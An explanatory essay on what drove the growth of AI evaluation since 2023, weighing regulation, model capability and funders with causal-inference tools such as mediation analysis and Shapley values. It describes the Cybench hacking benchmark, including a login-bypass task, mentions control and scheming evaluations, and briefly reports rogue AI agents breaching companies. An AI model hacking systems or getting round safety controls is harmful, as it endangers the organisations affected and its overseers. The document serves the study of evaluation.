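# How much of the growth in AI evaluation since 2023 was caused by regulation, by more capable models and by funders

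## What AI evaluation is and why its growth has three competing explanations

Artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation is the systematic testing of an AI model or system for abilities, behaviour or safety. For most of the field's history, scientists published standard tests that rival research teams used to compare their programs. Since 2023, companies, universities, charities and governments have greatly expanded this work, and they now also test whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon.

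People who work in AI evaluation or write about it give three reasons for its growth. Governments began to ask for tests. Models improved so quickly that old tests stopped working and new abilities needed measuring. A few funders chose to fund evaluation over other work. Each reason is partly true, and the dispute is over how much of the growth each explains.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes "evaluation" as a contested term. Some people use it only for tests of a model and its outputs, while others include studies of how a product affects its users or society once it is on the market. Anyone counting evaluations has to choose a meaning first, and the choice changes the total.

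### What an evaluation consists of

An evaluation needs a set of tasks, a model that attempts them, a rule for scoring the attempts, and a report. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) took 40 tasks from four "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams of hackers race to find a secret string, called the flag, in a deliberately flawed computer system. One of the tasks is a login page with one-time passwords. One of the files given to the solver reveals the username and password (both are "admin"), and another contains a programming error that lets an attacker skip the one-time password by sending the wrong type of value. A solver who spots both flaws can log in and read the flag.

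A language model produces only text, so the researchers connected each model to a program that ran the model's commands on a Linux machine and returned the results, for up to 15 rounds. A model scored 1 if it submitted the flag and 0 otherwise. The researchers also split tasks into smaller questions so that a model could earn partial credit. In one run on the login task, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly and reached the flag, although it named the wrong file as the source of the password flaw.

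The report gave results for eight models. Without hints, the best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%), and no model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken humans almost 25 hours. These human times are more informative than the percentage because they show what sort of problem the models could not solve in 2024.

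Cybench is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. It is also a *dangerous-capability evaluation*, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Many evaluations are quite different from Cybench. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts evaluations by the property they test: what a model can do when testers push it to its limit (capability), what it tends to do when left alone (propensity), and whether safety measures still hold when the model tries to get round them (control).

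Methods also vary, as does the time they take. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists automated question sets, agent tasks like those in Cybench, red teaming and human uplift studies. In red teaming, experts probe a model by hand for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Uplift studies compare people who have an AI model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The institute can run a light automated round in a few days, but a full round with expert red teaming, and perhaps an uplift study, can take several weeks.

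A university group can build a benchmark with a modest grant and public access to models, but testing an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off takes specialist staff and the developer's consent. Whatever increased the number of benchmarks may therefore have done little to increase this kind of testing.

### Who does the work

Developers test their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report issued with the model, describes a range of pre-release evaluations, and Anthropic's main competitors publish similar documents. Academic groups build many of the public benchmarks. For example, a team at Stanford built Cybench.

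The best-known nonprofit is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research (2026), which looks for deception and "scheming" in models, began as a nonprofit and announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Other testers are purely commercial, such as Irregular, which measures models' hacking skills for developers and governments.

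Governments run their own institutes. UK AISI has been building its testing team since November 2023. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models.

These categories overlap. UK AISI is one of METR's funders, and METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. British government money for METR could count as either government demand or a funder's choice.

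### The three explanations

*Regulatory pull* is evaluation work that exists because of a law, an official order or commitment, or the expectation of one. A government that wants to regulate only dangerous models must be able to identify them. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that much safety policy would be imprecise without evaluations, because the other available proxies for risk are so inaccurate. Governments started to act on this in 2023. Pillay (2024), in *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*, reported that leading developers had promised the Biden administration internal and external red teaming of their models, and that the European Union was making evaluations a requirement of its AI Act. A law can also increase testing before it takes effect, since a developer that expects a duty in two years has a reason to hire testers now. Much of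 the case for regulation as a cause rests on such anticipation, because few legal requirements were in force. Pillay found no binding obligation on leading models to undergo outside testing at the end of 2024, and the American testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026 is voluntary.

*Capability growth*, the rise in what models can do, creates evaluation work in two ways. First, existing tests reach *saturation*, when the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. In Pillay's examples, AI systems took five years to surpass humans on the ImageNet image-recognition challenge of 2010, but only one year to solve GLUE, a language test from 2018. Second, models gain abilities that nobody has measured. A model that can run commands for hours might be able to break into a network, unlike one that only answers questions, so someone has to test it. After testing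 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI concluded that practice networks without defenders would soon be too easy to rank the most capable models. If this explanation is right, the work would have arisen without regulation. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that companies were redesigning their hacking tests before the American government began to rethink its own. That evidence covers only one field in one year.

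Evaluators also need funding, so another explanation is *funder preference*, a grant-maker's choice to favour evaluation over other work it could have paid for. Most public evaluations come from nonprofits and governments, according to Pillay. Running one can cost between $1,000 and $10,000 per model, and designing it costs far more. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, complained to Pillay that philanthropists "effectively subsidize billion dollar companies". Leicht says funders concerned about AI safety kept the testing organisations going in their early days. The strongest version of the argument is that the same donors could have backed theoretical work, or research into the inner workings of models, and that many of the people now in evaluation would have followed the funding. Funder preference explains the growth of the nonprofits well, but it explains much less about the tests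 that developers run and pay for themselves.

When Apollo Research explained its change of legal form, it cited "a quickly growing market demand" for its research and evaluations, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three explanations. Customer demand could be a fourth cause, or it could itself result from more capable models or regulation. A company may buy tests because its agents have become powerful enough to cause damage, or because its lawyers expect a rule. Apollo expected demand to continue as capabilities and risks increased, which suggests that more capable models account for at least part of it.

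### Why the answer matters

The explanations give different forecasts for the day when one of the causes goes away.

| Event | If regulatory pull did most | If capability growth did most | If funder preference did most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government repeals its testing rules | Testing shrinks in that country, beginning with compliance work | Developers go on testing for their own reasons | Nonprofits go on while grants last |
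| A large funder leaves | Compliance budgets and state institutes carry the work | Developers, customers or investors take over the bill | Nonprofit and academic testing shrinks |
| Capability stalls | Each new model still goes through the required tests | Few new tests appear, because the old ones still separate models | Work continues for as long as donors stay worried |

A donor planning to leave the field would want to know whether anyone will replace the money, and a legislator considering repeal would want to know whether developers would keep evaluating their models without the law.

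Events rarely test these forecasts cleanly, but the Trump administration came close in June 2025, when it renamed the American institute and the commerce secretary attacked regulation carried out "under the guise of national security". Testing continued. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the renamed centre's core function stayed largely the same and that by May 2026 all five major American developers had agreed to give it early access to their models. Regulatory pull also predicts this outcome, because the government changed its language but kept its demand for tests, so the episode doesn't show that regulation never mattered much.

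### Counterfactuals, confounders and mediators

The Cybench paper shows why documents alone do not settle how much each cause contributed. Its introduction opens with the growing capabilities of language models. The next sentence cites the 2023 American executive order on AI, which urged more work on benchmarks for cyber risk. The acknowledgements thank Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, for funding. All three causes were present, and nothing in the paper indicates what the researchers would have done if one had been missing.

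That missing fact is a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if one cause had been absent and the others had stayed the same. Suppose a town paints a cycle lane in March, and its shops sell 30% more bicycles that summer than the summer before. The lane's effect is the difference between that summer's sales and what the shops would have sold that summer without the lane, not the 30% rise from the year before. Nobody can observe what sales would have been without the lane, so researchers have to estimate them, often from a similar town that painted no lane.

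A *confounder* affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, making them move together. If petrol prices jumped in the winter, they may have led the council to paint the lane and residents to buy bicycles, and sales would have risen even without the lane. A *mediator* is a step through which a cause acts. For example, the lane reduces accidents, and safer streets persuade parents to buy bicycles for their children. An analyst should adjust for petrol prices but not for accidents, because comparing towns with equal accident rates would leave out the sales that the lane caused by making streets safer.

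AI evaluation has plenty of both. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which sorts safety research by subject, links the growth of red teaming and safeguards to the deployment of chat models. Those models very probably drew legislators' attention too, so their release would confound any comparison between laws and tests. In a smaller case from the summer of 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed its voluntary testing framework weeks after rogue AI agents had breached several companies. The breaches gave developers a separate reason to test more, so even if hacking tests increased that autumn, the framework might not be the cause.

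Mediators are harder to handle, because one explanation can act through another. In May 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering a mandatory review of models before release, and Tom's Hardware named Anthropic's Mythos model as the reported catalyst. If such an order had followed and increased testing, capability would have caused the growth through regulation. Funding can also act through regulation. Leicht points out that many prominent evaluation organisations share their funders with policy groups that campaign to have evaluations written into law. If those campaigns succeed, the resulting evaluation work would be attributed to regulation in a simple tally, even though it began with a donor's decision.

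No known study divides the growth of AI evaluation among the three causes. The existing evidence is mostly counts, which need careful interpretation. *Brainrot* (2026) finds roughly 600 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, but their share of all papers rose only from about 9% to 12%, so much of the increase reflects the growth of AI research as a whole. Researchers in other fields have separated competing causes using dates, comparison groups and funding records. The same kinds of records now exist for AI evaluation, but gaps in them limit what each method can show.

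## Stating the question so that it has an answer

"How much of the growth in AI evaluation did regulation cause?" has many answers because it leaves out what grew, when it grew and what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study sets out to find its *estimand*. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, advise researchers to state it precisely and without reference to any statistical model. *Theoretical and empirical estimands*, a set of working notes for a study of civil society laws and foreign aid, follows their advice and calls for an imagined intervention, a quantity for each unit, and a population. For AI evaluation, these could be the absence of a testing law, the number of tests run on each model, and every model released in a given period.

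### Growth of what, and over which years

Growth in evaluation can be measured in papers, staff, money or completed tests, and the three causes probably affect each measure differently. University grants tend to produce papers, while legal duties on developers tend to produce tests and compliance staff, and much of that work stays unpublished. Counting only papers therefore tends to suggest that funders mattered and laws did not. The result also depends on whether we count benchmarks or test runs. Cybench introduced one benchmark and ran it on eight models, so a year with more new models would have more test runs even if nobody wrote a new benchmark.

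The baseline year should come before any of the causes began to change. Developers promised the Biden administration in 2023 that they would test their models, so a 2024 baseline already includes the early effects of those promises and understates the effect of regulation.

The end date matters because a cause may only bring forward something that would have happened anyway. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that triggers asthma in someone who would have developed it later. The usual formulas cannot account for such cases. Suppose a developer hires ten testers in 2024 because it expects a legal duty, but would have hired them in 2026 anyway because of what its models could do by then. An analyst who counts staff at the end of 2025 would find that the law added ten testers, but would find no effect at the end of 2027. Counting years of work avoids the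 problem, since the law added 20 tester-years by either date.

Growth in absolute numbers also needs a different explanation from growth as a share. *Brainrot*'s counts of safety papers show the difference. If safety papers had kept their 2022 share of all papers, there would have been about 1,500 in 2025 instead of about 2,000. About 900 of the 1,400 papers added since 2022 therefore match the growth of AI research as a whole, and the other 500 or so reflect a shift towards safety. Funder preference is mainly an explanation of such shifts.

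Percentages credited to a cause need similar care. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns that a cause responsible for a small proportion of cases where a disease is common may account for a higher rate of disease than one responsible for a large proportion where it is rare. If a law caused 20% of 500 new tests in one country and 50% of 40 in another, it caused 100 tests in the first country and 20 in the second.

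### Compared with which world

Each cause needs its own imagined alternative. "No regulation" could mean no binding laws, no official requests of any kind, or a world in which nobody expected a law. "No capability growth" could mean that the best models of 2022 were still the best today. For funders, the natural comparison is a world in which donors had the same money but spread it across safety research without favouring evaluation. A comparison with a world in which donors had no money would test the effect of philanthropy as a whole, not just the effect of their preference for evaluation.

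The effect of removing regulation also depends on how it is removed. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* criticises health measures based on the hypothetical removal of an outcome as ambiguous, and the hypothetical removal of regulation is ambiguous too. If laws disappeared because voters lost interest in AI risk, donors and developers would probably lose interest as well. If a court struck down a testing law, voters, donors and developers would still worry about the risk. The court ruling is the better comparison because it changes little besides the law.

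A complete version of the question might be: how many more dangerous-capability evaluations did developers and outside testers complete between January 2023 and December 2025 than they would have if no government had requested or required them, and nobody had expected one to? In this comparison, the models stay the same but donors are free to react. With these conditions stated, two researchers who disagreed about the answer would at least be answering the same question.

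### Sorting the hard cases

Decisions are easier to sort than organisations. For each piece of work, an analyst can ask whose decision would have had to be different for the work not to happen.

A legal duty to test counts as regulation, but only the testing it adds should be attributed to it. Suppose a developer ran ten tests on each model until a law required twelve. The law seems to have added two tests. But if the developer would otherwise have cut its tests to eight to save money, the law added four. If new abilities in its models would have led it to run twelve anyway, the law added none.

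A voluntary commitment counts as regulation if a government asked for it, because a different government might not have asked. The promises to the Biden administration therefore count. A company's own safety policy doesn't, unless there is evidence that the company wrote it to prevent a law. Companies can also easily promise what they already do, so the analyst should again count only the testing that the commitment added.

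An expected law counts as regulation from the time people had good reason to expect it, even if it never passes. This rule requires strong evidence, such as a budget or hiring plan that names the bill, because otherwise almost any test since 2023 could be attributed to a law that somebody might have expected. Where there is no such evidence, it is best to leave the work unassigned and report the result with and without that work.

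UK AISI is harder to place because it both carries out government policy and funds other organisations. Tests that it runs or commissions to inform the government count as regulation. Its grants count as funder preference if it could have spent the same money on another kind of research. By this rule, METR's contract with the EU's AI Office counts as regulation, while METR's support from UK AISI counts as funder preference if it came as an open grant. The rule doesn't help in estimating what would happen if ministers closed the institute, because its tests and grants would both stop. For that question, it makes more sense to treat the institute as a single cause.

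### How the causes act on one another

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to whatever it affects. Here, capability has arrows to evaluation, regulation and funding, since alarming models prompt legislators and donors to act. Regulation has an arrow to evaluation and another to funding, because a new law may persuade a donor to pay for the tests that regulators will need. Funding has an arrow to evaluation.

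Leicht notes that funders also support groups campaigning for evaluation laws, so funding may affect regulation, and a worrying test result may prompt a law too. Dating each event keeps the explanation from being circular, because grants in 2022 can affect a law in 2024, which can affect grants in 2025.

In this graph, capability confounds the effect of law on evaluation, and funding partly mediates it. An invented example shows how much of that effect an analyst misses by adjusting for funding. Suppose evaluation grew by 100 units and we knew how much it would have grown under every combination of causes.

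| Causes present | Growth | Part that needs this whole combination |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 30 | 30 |
| Regulation | 5 | 5 |
| Funders | 5 | 5 |
| Capability and regulation | 60 | 25 |
| Capability and funders | 50 | 15 |
| Regulation and funders | 15 | 5 |
| All three | 100 | 15 |

The last column comes from subtraction. Capability alone produces 30 units and regulation alone produces 5, but together they produce 60, so 25 units need both. All three causes together produce 100 units. Single causes and pairs account for 85 of these, so the remaining 15 need all three.

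Now suppose that capable models would exist with or without a law, and that funders pay for evaluation only because there is one. Growth is 100 with the law and the funders it attracts, and would have been 30 without them, so the *total effect* of the law is 70.

A *direct effect* excludes whatever the cause does through a mediator, which here is funding. If an analyst compares only places with equal funding, the law adds 30 units where no funder pays (60 minus 30) and 50 where funders do pay (100 minus 50). Both are correct direct effects, and both are well below the total effect of 70. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, calls this a *controlled* direct effect, because the analyst fixes the mediator at a chosen level. For the *natural* direct effect, the analyst keeps the mediator at the level it would have had without the cause. Funders would have paid nothing without the law,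 so the natural direct effect is 30.

The natural indirect effect is what the funders would add if they behaved as though there were a law when there was none. That is 20 units (50 minus 30). The direct and indirect effects add up to only 50 units. The missing 20 need both the law and the funders, and the table lists them as the 5 that need that pair and the 15 that need all three causes. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects* warns that separate analyses of mediation and interaction give inaccurate estimates when the same variable both mediates and interacts, and recommends estimating the parts together.

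Pearl gives a medical example of how a direct effect can mislead. A patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at zero, the amount the patient takes without the drug, the drug appears to do nothing. In a country where only donors can pay testers, a law that requires tests would also appear to do nothing if the analyst held donations at their level before the law.

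Researchers often make this mistake. Obesity kills partly by causing diabetes and heart disease, so a study that adjusts for those conditions will underestimate the total risk of obesity. *How Dangerous Is Obesity?* cites a review by Flegal and colleagues in which 34 of 97 studies were "possibly over-adjusted" in this way.

The error can also make an effect look too large. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) simulates the effect of education on breast cancer. In the simulation, education lowers the risk of cancer by reducing smoking but raises it by other routes. The total effect of higher education is a 2 percentage point increase in risk, but adjusting for smoking raises the estimate to 13 points. Something similar would happen in AI evaluation if laws drove donors away, say because donors decided that the government was now taking care of testing. In the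 example, growth would then be 60 with the law and no donors, and 50 with donors and no law, so the law's total effect would be 10. An analyst who held funding constant would still report 30 or 50.

Holding funding constant can also introduce bias if something else affects both funding and evaluation, as Smit and colleagues explain. Suppose some countries have energetic researchers who attract grants and also run tests. If two countries have equal funding but only one has a law, the country without the law probably got its money some other way, perhaps through such researchers. The tests those researchers run then make the law's effect look smaller than it is.

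If we put capability, law and funding into one regression, the coefficient for funding would be close to a total effect, while the coefficients for law and capability would leave out everything that passes through the other variables. Epidemiologists call the mistake of reading all such coefficients as the same kind of effect the "Table 2 fallacy", after the place in a paper where they usually appear. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* credits Westreich and Greenland with popularising the term in 2013. *Interpreting mutual adjustment for multiple indicators of socioeconomic position* adds that if we read each coefficient as the effect of what is unique to one variable, whatever the variables have in common appears to have no effect.

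### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

In the invented example, two valid ways of measuring the causes' effects give different totals. Growth would have been 15 without capability, 50 without regulation and 60 without funders, so removing each cause in turn loses 85, 50 and 40 units, or 175 in all. Adding each cause alone to a world with none of them gives 30, 5 and 5 units, or 40 in all.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a model in which an effect occurs once a full set of conditions is in place. It calls the full set a *sufficient cause* and each condition in it a *component cause*. Flipping a light switch is only one component cause of the light coming on, because the light also needs a bulb, wiring and power. Many evaluations seem to work like this. A test of whether a model can break into a network may need a model good enough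 to be worth testing, someone who wants the answer and someone to pay. Without any one of them the test would not happen, so the whole test can be attributed to each.

Their numerical example uses invented rates of head and neck cancer. People who neither smoke nor drink have one case per 100,000 person-years. Drinkers who don't smoke have three, smokers who don't drink have four, and people who do both have twelve. Without smoking, this last group would have had three cases, so smoking accounts for nine of the twelve, or 75%. Without drinking, it would have had four, so drinking accounts for eight, or 67%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some cases need both smoking and drinking. On the simplest reading, one of the twelve cases would occur anyway, smoking alone adds three, drinking alone adds two, and the other six need both, so they are counted in both percentages.

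The 175 is calculated in the same way. The 40 units that need only one cause count once, the 45 that need two causes count twice, and the 15 that need all three count three times, so the total is 40 + 90 + 45 = 175.

The shares of an outcome attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, but people often reason as if they cannot. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares for smoking, diet and alcohol, and replied that too little was left over. Rothman and Greenland call that reply fallacious, because the same cancer can have several causes and the sum has no upper limit. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, notes that the error persists even though clear refutations go back 80 years. It would be the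 same error to argue that capability can explain at most half the growth in AI evaluation because regulation explains half.

The shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose a law requires a hacking test that a donor would have paid for anyway. The test would still happen if either the law or the donor were removed, so each gets a share of zero. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) shows that such redundancy leads studies to underestimate real causes and can make a true cause look like no cause at all. So even if testing would have carried on without a law, the law may still have contributed to the testing that took place.

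### Shapley's rule for dividing the total

Sometimes people need shares that add up to 100%. The best-known way to get them is the Shapley value, which dates to a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*). It is an estimate of what each player brings to a group, or, as Shapley (1967) describes it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

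Applying it here means adding the causes one at a time, crediting each with the growth it adds, and averaging each cause's credit over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Capability adds | Regulation adds | Funders add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, regulation, funders | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Capability, funders, regulation | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Regulation, capability, funders | 55 | 5 | 40 |
| Regulation, funders, capability | 85 | 5 | 10 |
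| Funders, capability, regulation | 45 | 50 | 5 |
| Funders, regulation, capability | 85 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 55 | 25 | 20 |

The averaging credits each cause with the growth it produces alone and an equal part of any growth that needs several causes. Capability gets its own 30, half of the 25 that needs both capability and regulation, half of the 15 that needs both capability and funders, and a third of the 15 that needs all three, for a total of 55.

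The equal split is a convention. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists the conditions that define the rule. The shares must add up to the total (efficiency), relabelling the players must not change what each one gets (symmetry), and the shares for two games added together must be the sum of the shares for each (linearity). Only one rule meets all of these conditions, but that doesn't make its shares measurements, because no experiment could show that regulation caused 12.5 of the 25 units that needed both regulation and capability. Rothman and Greenland give the example of a breed of fowl whose legs turn yellow only if the birds have certain genes and also eat yellow corn. They see no reasonable way to divide the causation between the two.

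Other conventions give very different results. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry condition, so that an analyst can use only the orders that fit a known causal graph. If capability leads to regulation and regulation leads to funding, only one order remains, and the shares become 30 for capability, 30 for regulation and 40 for funders. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) notes that one might prefer to credit either root causes or immediate causes. Reversing the order gives capability 85, regulation 10 and funders 5. Putting the root cause first increases its share when a later cause could have produced the same growth, because the method credits that growth to whichever cause it adds first. In this example, some of the growth requires several causes together, so the method credits it to the last one added, and capability gets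 a smaller share when it goes first.

All these shares come from the same seven growth figures, so better data would not settle which to use. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* takes a similar view of the County Health Rankings, an American index that weights social and economic factors at 40%, health behaviours at 30%, clinical care at 20% and the physical environment at 10%. It accepts such weights for ranking places, as long as users admit that the weights reflect value judgments, but not for making policy.

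### Which number to use

| Question | Answer in units |
|---|---|
| How much less growth would there have been without the law, if donors had paid anyway? | 50 |
| How much less, if donors paid only because of the law? | 70 |
| How much less without the funders, with the law and the models unchanged? | 40 |
| How much less without more capable models, if the law and the grants had come anyway? | 85 |
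| How much less, if the law and the grants came only because of those models? | 100 |
| How much would a first law add in a country with capable models but no donors? | 30 |
| How should a report share out credit so that it adds up to 100? | 55, 25 and 20, under Shapley's rule |

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that Shapley's rule is better than simply comparing the world with and without an actor, which can give strange results when several actors contribute. He has a point about credit, because if a legislature, a donor and a developer each claimed all the growth that would have been lost without them, together they would claim 175 units when there were only 100.

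For deciding what to do next, though, the simple comparison is usually right. Suppose a donor's money could instead produce 30 equally valuable units of other research. If the law and the models stay as they are, moving the money would lose 40 units of evaluation to gain those 30, so the donor should keep funding evaluation. Comparing the 30 units with the funders' Shapley share of 20 would wrongly suggest that the donor should leave.

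A legislator considering repeal should be careful even with the 50 or 70 units in the table, which are the growth that would never have happened without the law. Repealing the law now might reduce evaluation by less than that, because the testers are already trained and the test suites already exist.

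## Measuring the growth in papers, money and staff

Dividing growth among causes requires a figure for the growth, and the published figures differ widely. Four counts cover both 2023 and 2025.

| Count | 2023 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety papers accepted at three leading conferences | 101 | 744 | 7.4 times |
| AI safety preprints found by keyword | 890 | 3,813 | 4.3 times |
| Submissions to the NeurIPS conference's datasets and benchmarks track | 987 | 1,995 | 2.0 times |
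| All papers accepted at the three conferences | 6,619 | 12,249 | 1.9 times |

None of these counts covers only AI evaluation. The two safety counts include a lot of research that isn't evaluation, and the benchmarks track also accepts datasets for training models.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

The sevenfold figure comes from a 2026 project that classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four groups: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers under AI safety.

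The conferences accepted 1.85 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2023, and safety's share of them grew 3.98 times, from 1.5% to 6.1%. Together, these increases multiplied the number of safety papers by 7.4.

Dividing the 643 extra papers between the growth of the conferences and the rise in safety's share is harder. If safety had kept its 2023 share, 2025 would have had 187 safety papers, so conference growth accounts for 86 of the extra papers, or 13%. If the share had risen but the conferences had stayed at their 2023 size, there would have been 402, so conference growth accounts for 342, or 53%. The two estimates differ by 256 papers, which needed both changes. The growth factors, 1.85 for the conferences and 3.98 for the share, are the better figures to report because they don't depend on the order of the calculation.

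Capability growth could explain both factors, because better models probably also drew more people into AI research. An analyst who looks only at the share will therefore tend to underestimate the effect of capability.

The definition of "safety" affects the measured growth even more than the arithmetic does. The language model classified 48 papers from 2022 as safety papers, or 1.0% of the total, while *Brainrot* counted about 600. By 2025 the model's narrower count had grown more than 15-fold and *Brainrot*'s little more than threefold. A small category can multiply quickly when researchers in neighbouring fields take up its subjects, so the field looks newer under the narrower definition than under the wider one.

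Of the 2,328 safety papers, 55 (2.4%) are dangerous-capability evaluations, compared with 657 on interpretability, the study of models' inner workings. Almost none of the 55 date from before 2023, so their growth rate would be calculated from a base of a few papers. Including the 286 papers on red teaming brings the number of evaluation papers to 341, or 15% of the safety papers. These counts also leave out new tests of mathematics or programming, which would probably be classed under general capabilities.

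Counts of conference papers also miss evaluations published elsewhere. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey that groups papers by research agenda, lists 34 papers on capability evaluations, 13 on tests of autonomy and 6 on biological and chemical weapons. The conference classification has only three papers under biological risk in eight years, although its dangerous-capability group may contain others. Specialists in weapons testing apparently publish most of their work as reports or preprints, and may not publish some of it.

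### New benchmarks

The number of submissions to the datasets and benchmarks track at NeurIPS comes closer to a count of new tests. The track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174 (NeurIPS, 2021). *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 987 submissions in 2023, 1,820 in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, and concludes that growth is levelling off. A later NeurIPS post says submissions doubled every year through 2024, but the rise from 484 to 987 took two years.

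The rest of the conference grew almost as fast. Paper Copilot, a website that collects conference statistics, lists 12,345 main-track submissions in 2023. *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (2025), a forum post by a user called root, gives 21,575 for 2025. Submissions therefore grew by a factor of 1.75 in the main track and 2.02 in the benchmarks track, so the benchmarks track grew only 16% relative to the main track.

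| Year | Benchmarks track | Main track | Benchmark submissions per 100 in the main track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 9,122 | 5 |
| 2023 | 987 | 12,345 | 8 |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 15,671 | 12 |
| 2025 | 1,995 | 21,575 | 9 |

Benchmark-making grew largely in step with AI research, at least between 2023 and 2025, whereas most of the growth in safety papers came from their rising share of AI research. Anyone who claims that laws or donors caused a surge in benchmarks has to explain why the surge is so small by this measure, or show that it happened in a narrower field such as hacking tests.

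The fall from 12 to 9 in 2025 is hard to interpret because NeurIPS began that year to require authors to host datasets on lasting public sites and describe them in a machine-readable format. Some researchers may have submitted elsewhere to avoid the extra work.

A bigger break in the series came in 2026, when NeurIPS (2026) renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and widened it to include critiques and repeat studies of existing tests. Some of that work used to go to the main track, so submissions could jump in 2026 without any new research. An analyst could continue the series by counting only papers that introduce a dataset as part of a benchmark or evaluation, which made up 84% of accepted papers in 2025.

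### Errors from classifiers and keywords

A classifier that makes the same kinds of mistakes every year can still give the wrong growth rate. Suppose the language model wrongly labelled one in 200 non-safety conference papers as safety papers and missed no real safety papers. It would have added 33 false papers in 2023 and 58 in 2025. The true counts would then be 68 and 686, a tenfold rise.

Missed papers can instead make the growth look larger than it was. If the model missed a fifth of safety papers in both years, the growth rate would stay the same. But researchers may have described their work in different words in 2023. If that led the model to miss half of the safety papers from 2023, and it missed a fifth of those from 2025, the true rise would be only 4.6 times. The project publishes the model's reasoning for each safety paper, so checking the 101 papers from 2023 would be easy.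 Finding missed papers would take more work, because someone would have to read a random sample of the thousands that the model rejected.

Other classifiers can exaggerate growth. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) trained its safety classifier on labels from simple rules, keeping only the rules that reached at least 74% precision. Most rules used keywords or similar clues, but ETO also considered publication year. Year helps identify safety papers because older ones are rarer, but using it in a study of growth can create part of the measured rise.

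The keyword count of preprints, papers that researchers post online before peer review, uses one combined search and counts each paper once. This avoids the double counting that comes from adding up separate searches for each subject, but the count has different weaknesses because what a term means and who uses it can change. Preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 because companies adopted it as a standard way to train chat models. Use of the term "red teaming" could spread in the same way. The count can also miss early work. A search for "dangerous capabilities" finds little from before people used the phrase, even if they were already running such tests.

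The choice of search terms can change a count severalfold. When the compiler of the keyword data removed the bare word "interpretability" from one search because it matched so much ordinary machine learning work, the count fell to a fraction of its former size. Removing each term in turn would show whether the growth rate depends on any one of them.

Searching by citation does not rely on keywords, but it favours recent work. One database of nearly 4,000 safety papers started from about 350 known papers and added others that cited at least three of them. A paper from 2020 cannot cite work from 2023, so this method finds fewer early papers when the starting list is mostly recent. The database's compiler acknowledges that papers from 2020 and 2021 are probably missing.

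### Who paid for evaluation

A 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety lists 79 grants and public budgets worth $763.6 million. It labels $96.7 million of this as evaluation funding, nearly all from 2024 and 2025.

| Payer | $ million | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | 36.5 | A budget of C$50 million over five years |
| Australia's AI safety institute | 19.7 | A budget of A$29.9 million over four years |
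| The American institute, now CAISI | 10.0 | Public funding in 2024 |
| Schmidt Sciences, a charity | 10.0 | Funding in 2025 for the science of evaluation |
| The EU's AI Office | 9.8 | €9.08 million |
| AI Safety Fund, under an AI industry body | 9.2 | Grant rounds in 2024 and 2025 |
| Open Philanthropy | 1.5 | Grant money |

Governments provide $76 million of this, or 79%, but that share is weak evidence that state demand drove the growth, because the total omits a large amount of charitable funding. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, reports about $25 million from one of its calls for proposals. Adding that sum cuts the government share to 62%, or 63% if the $1.5 million was part of the same call.

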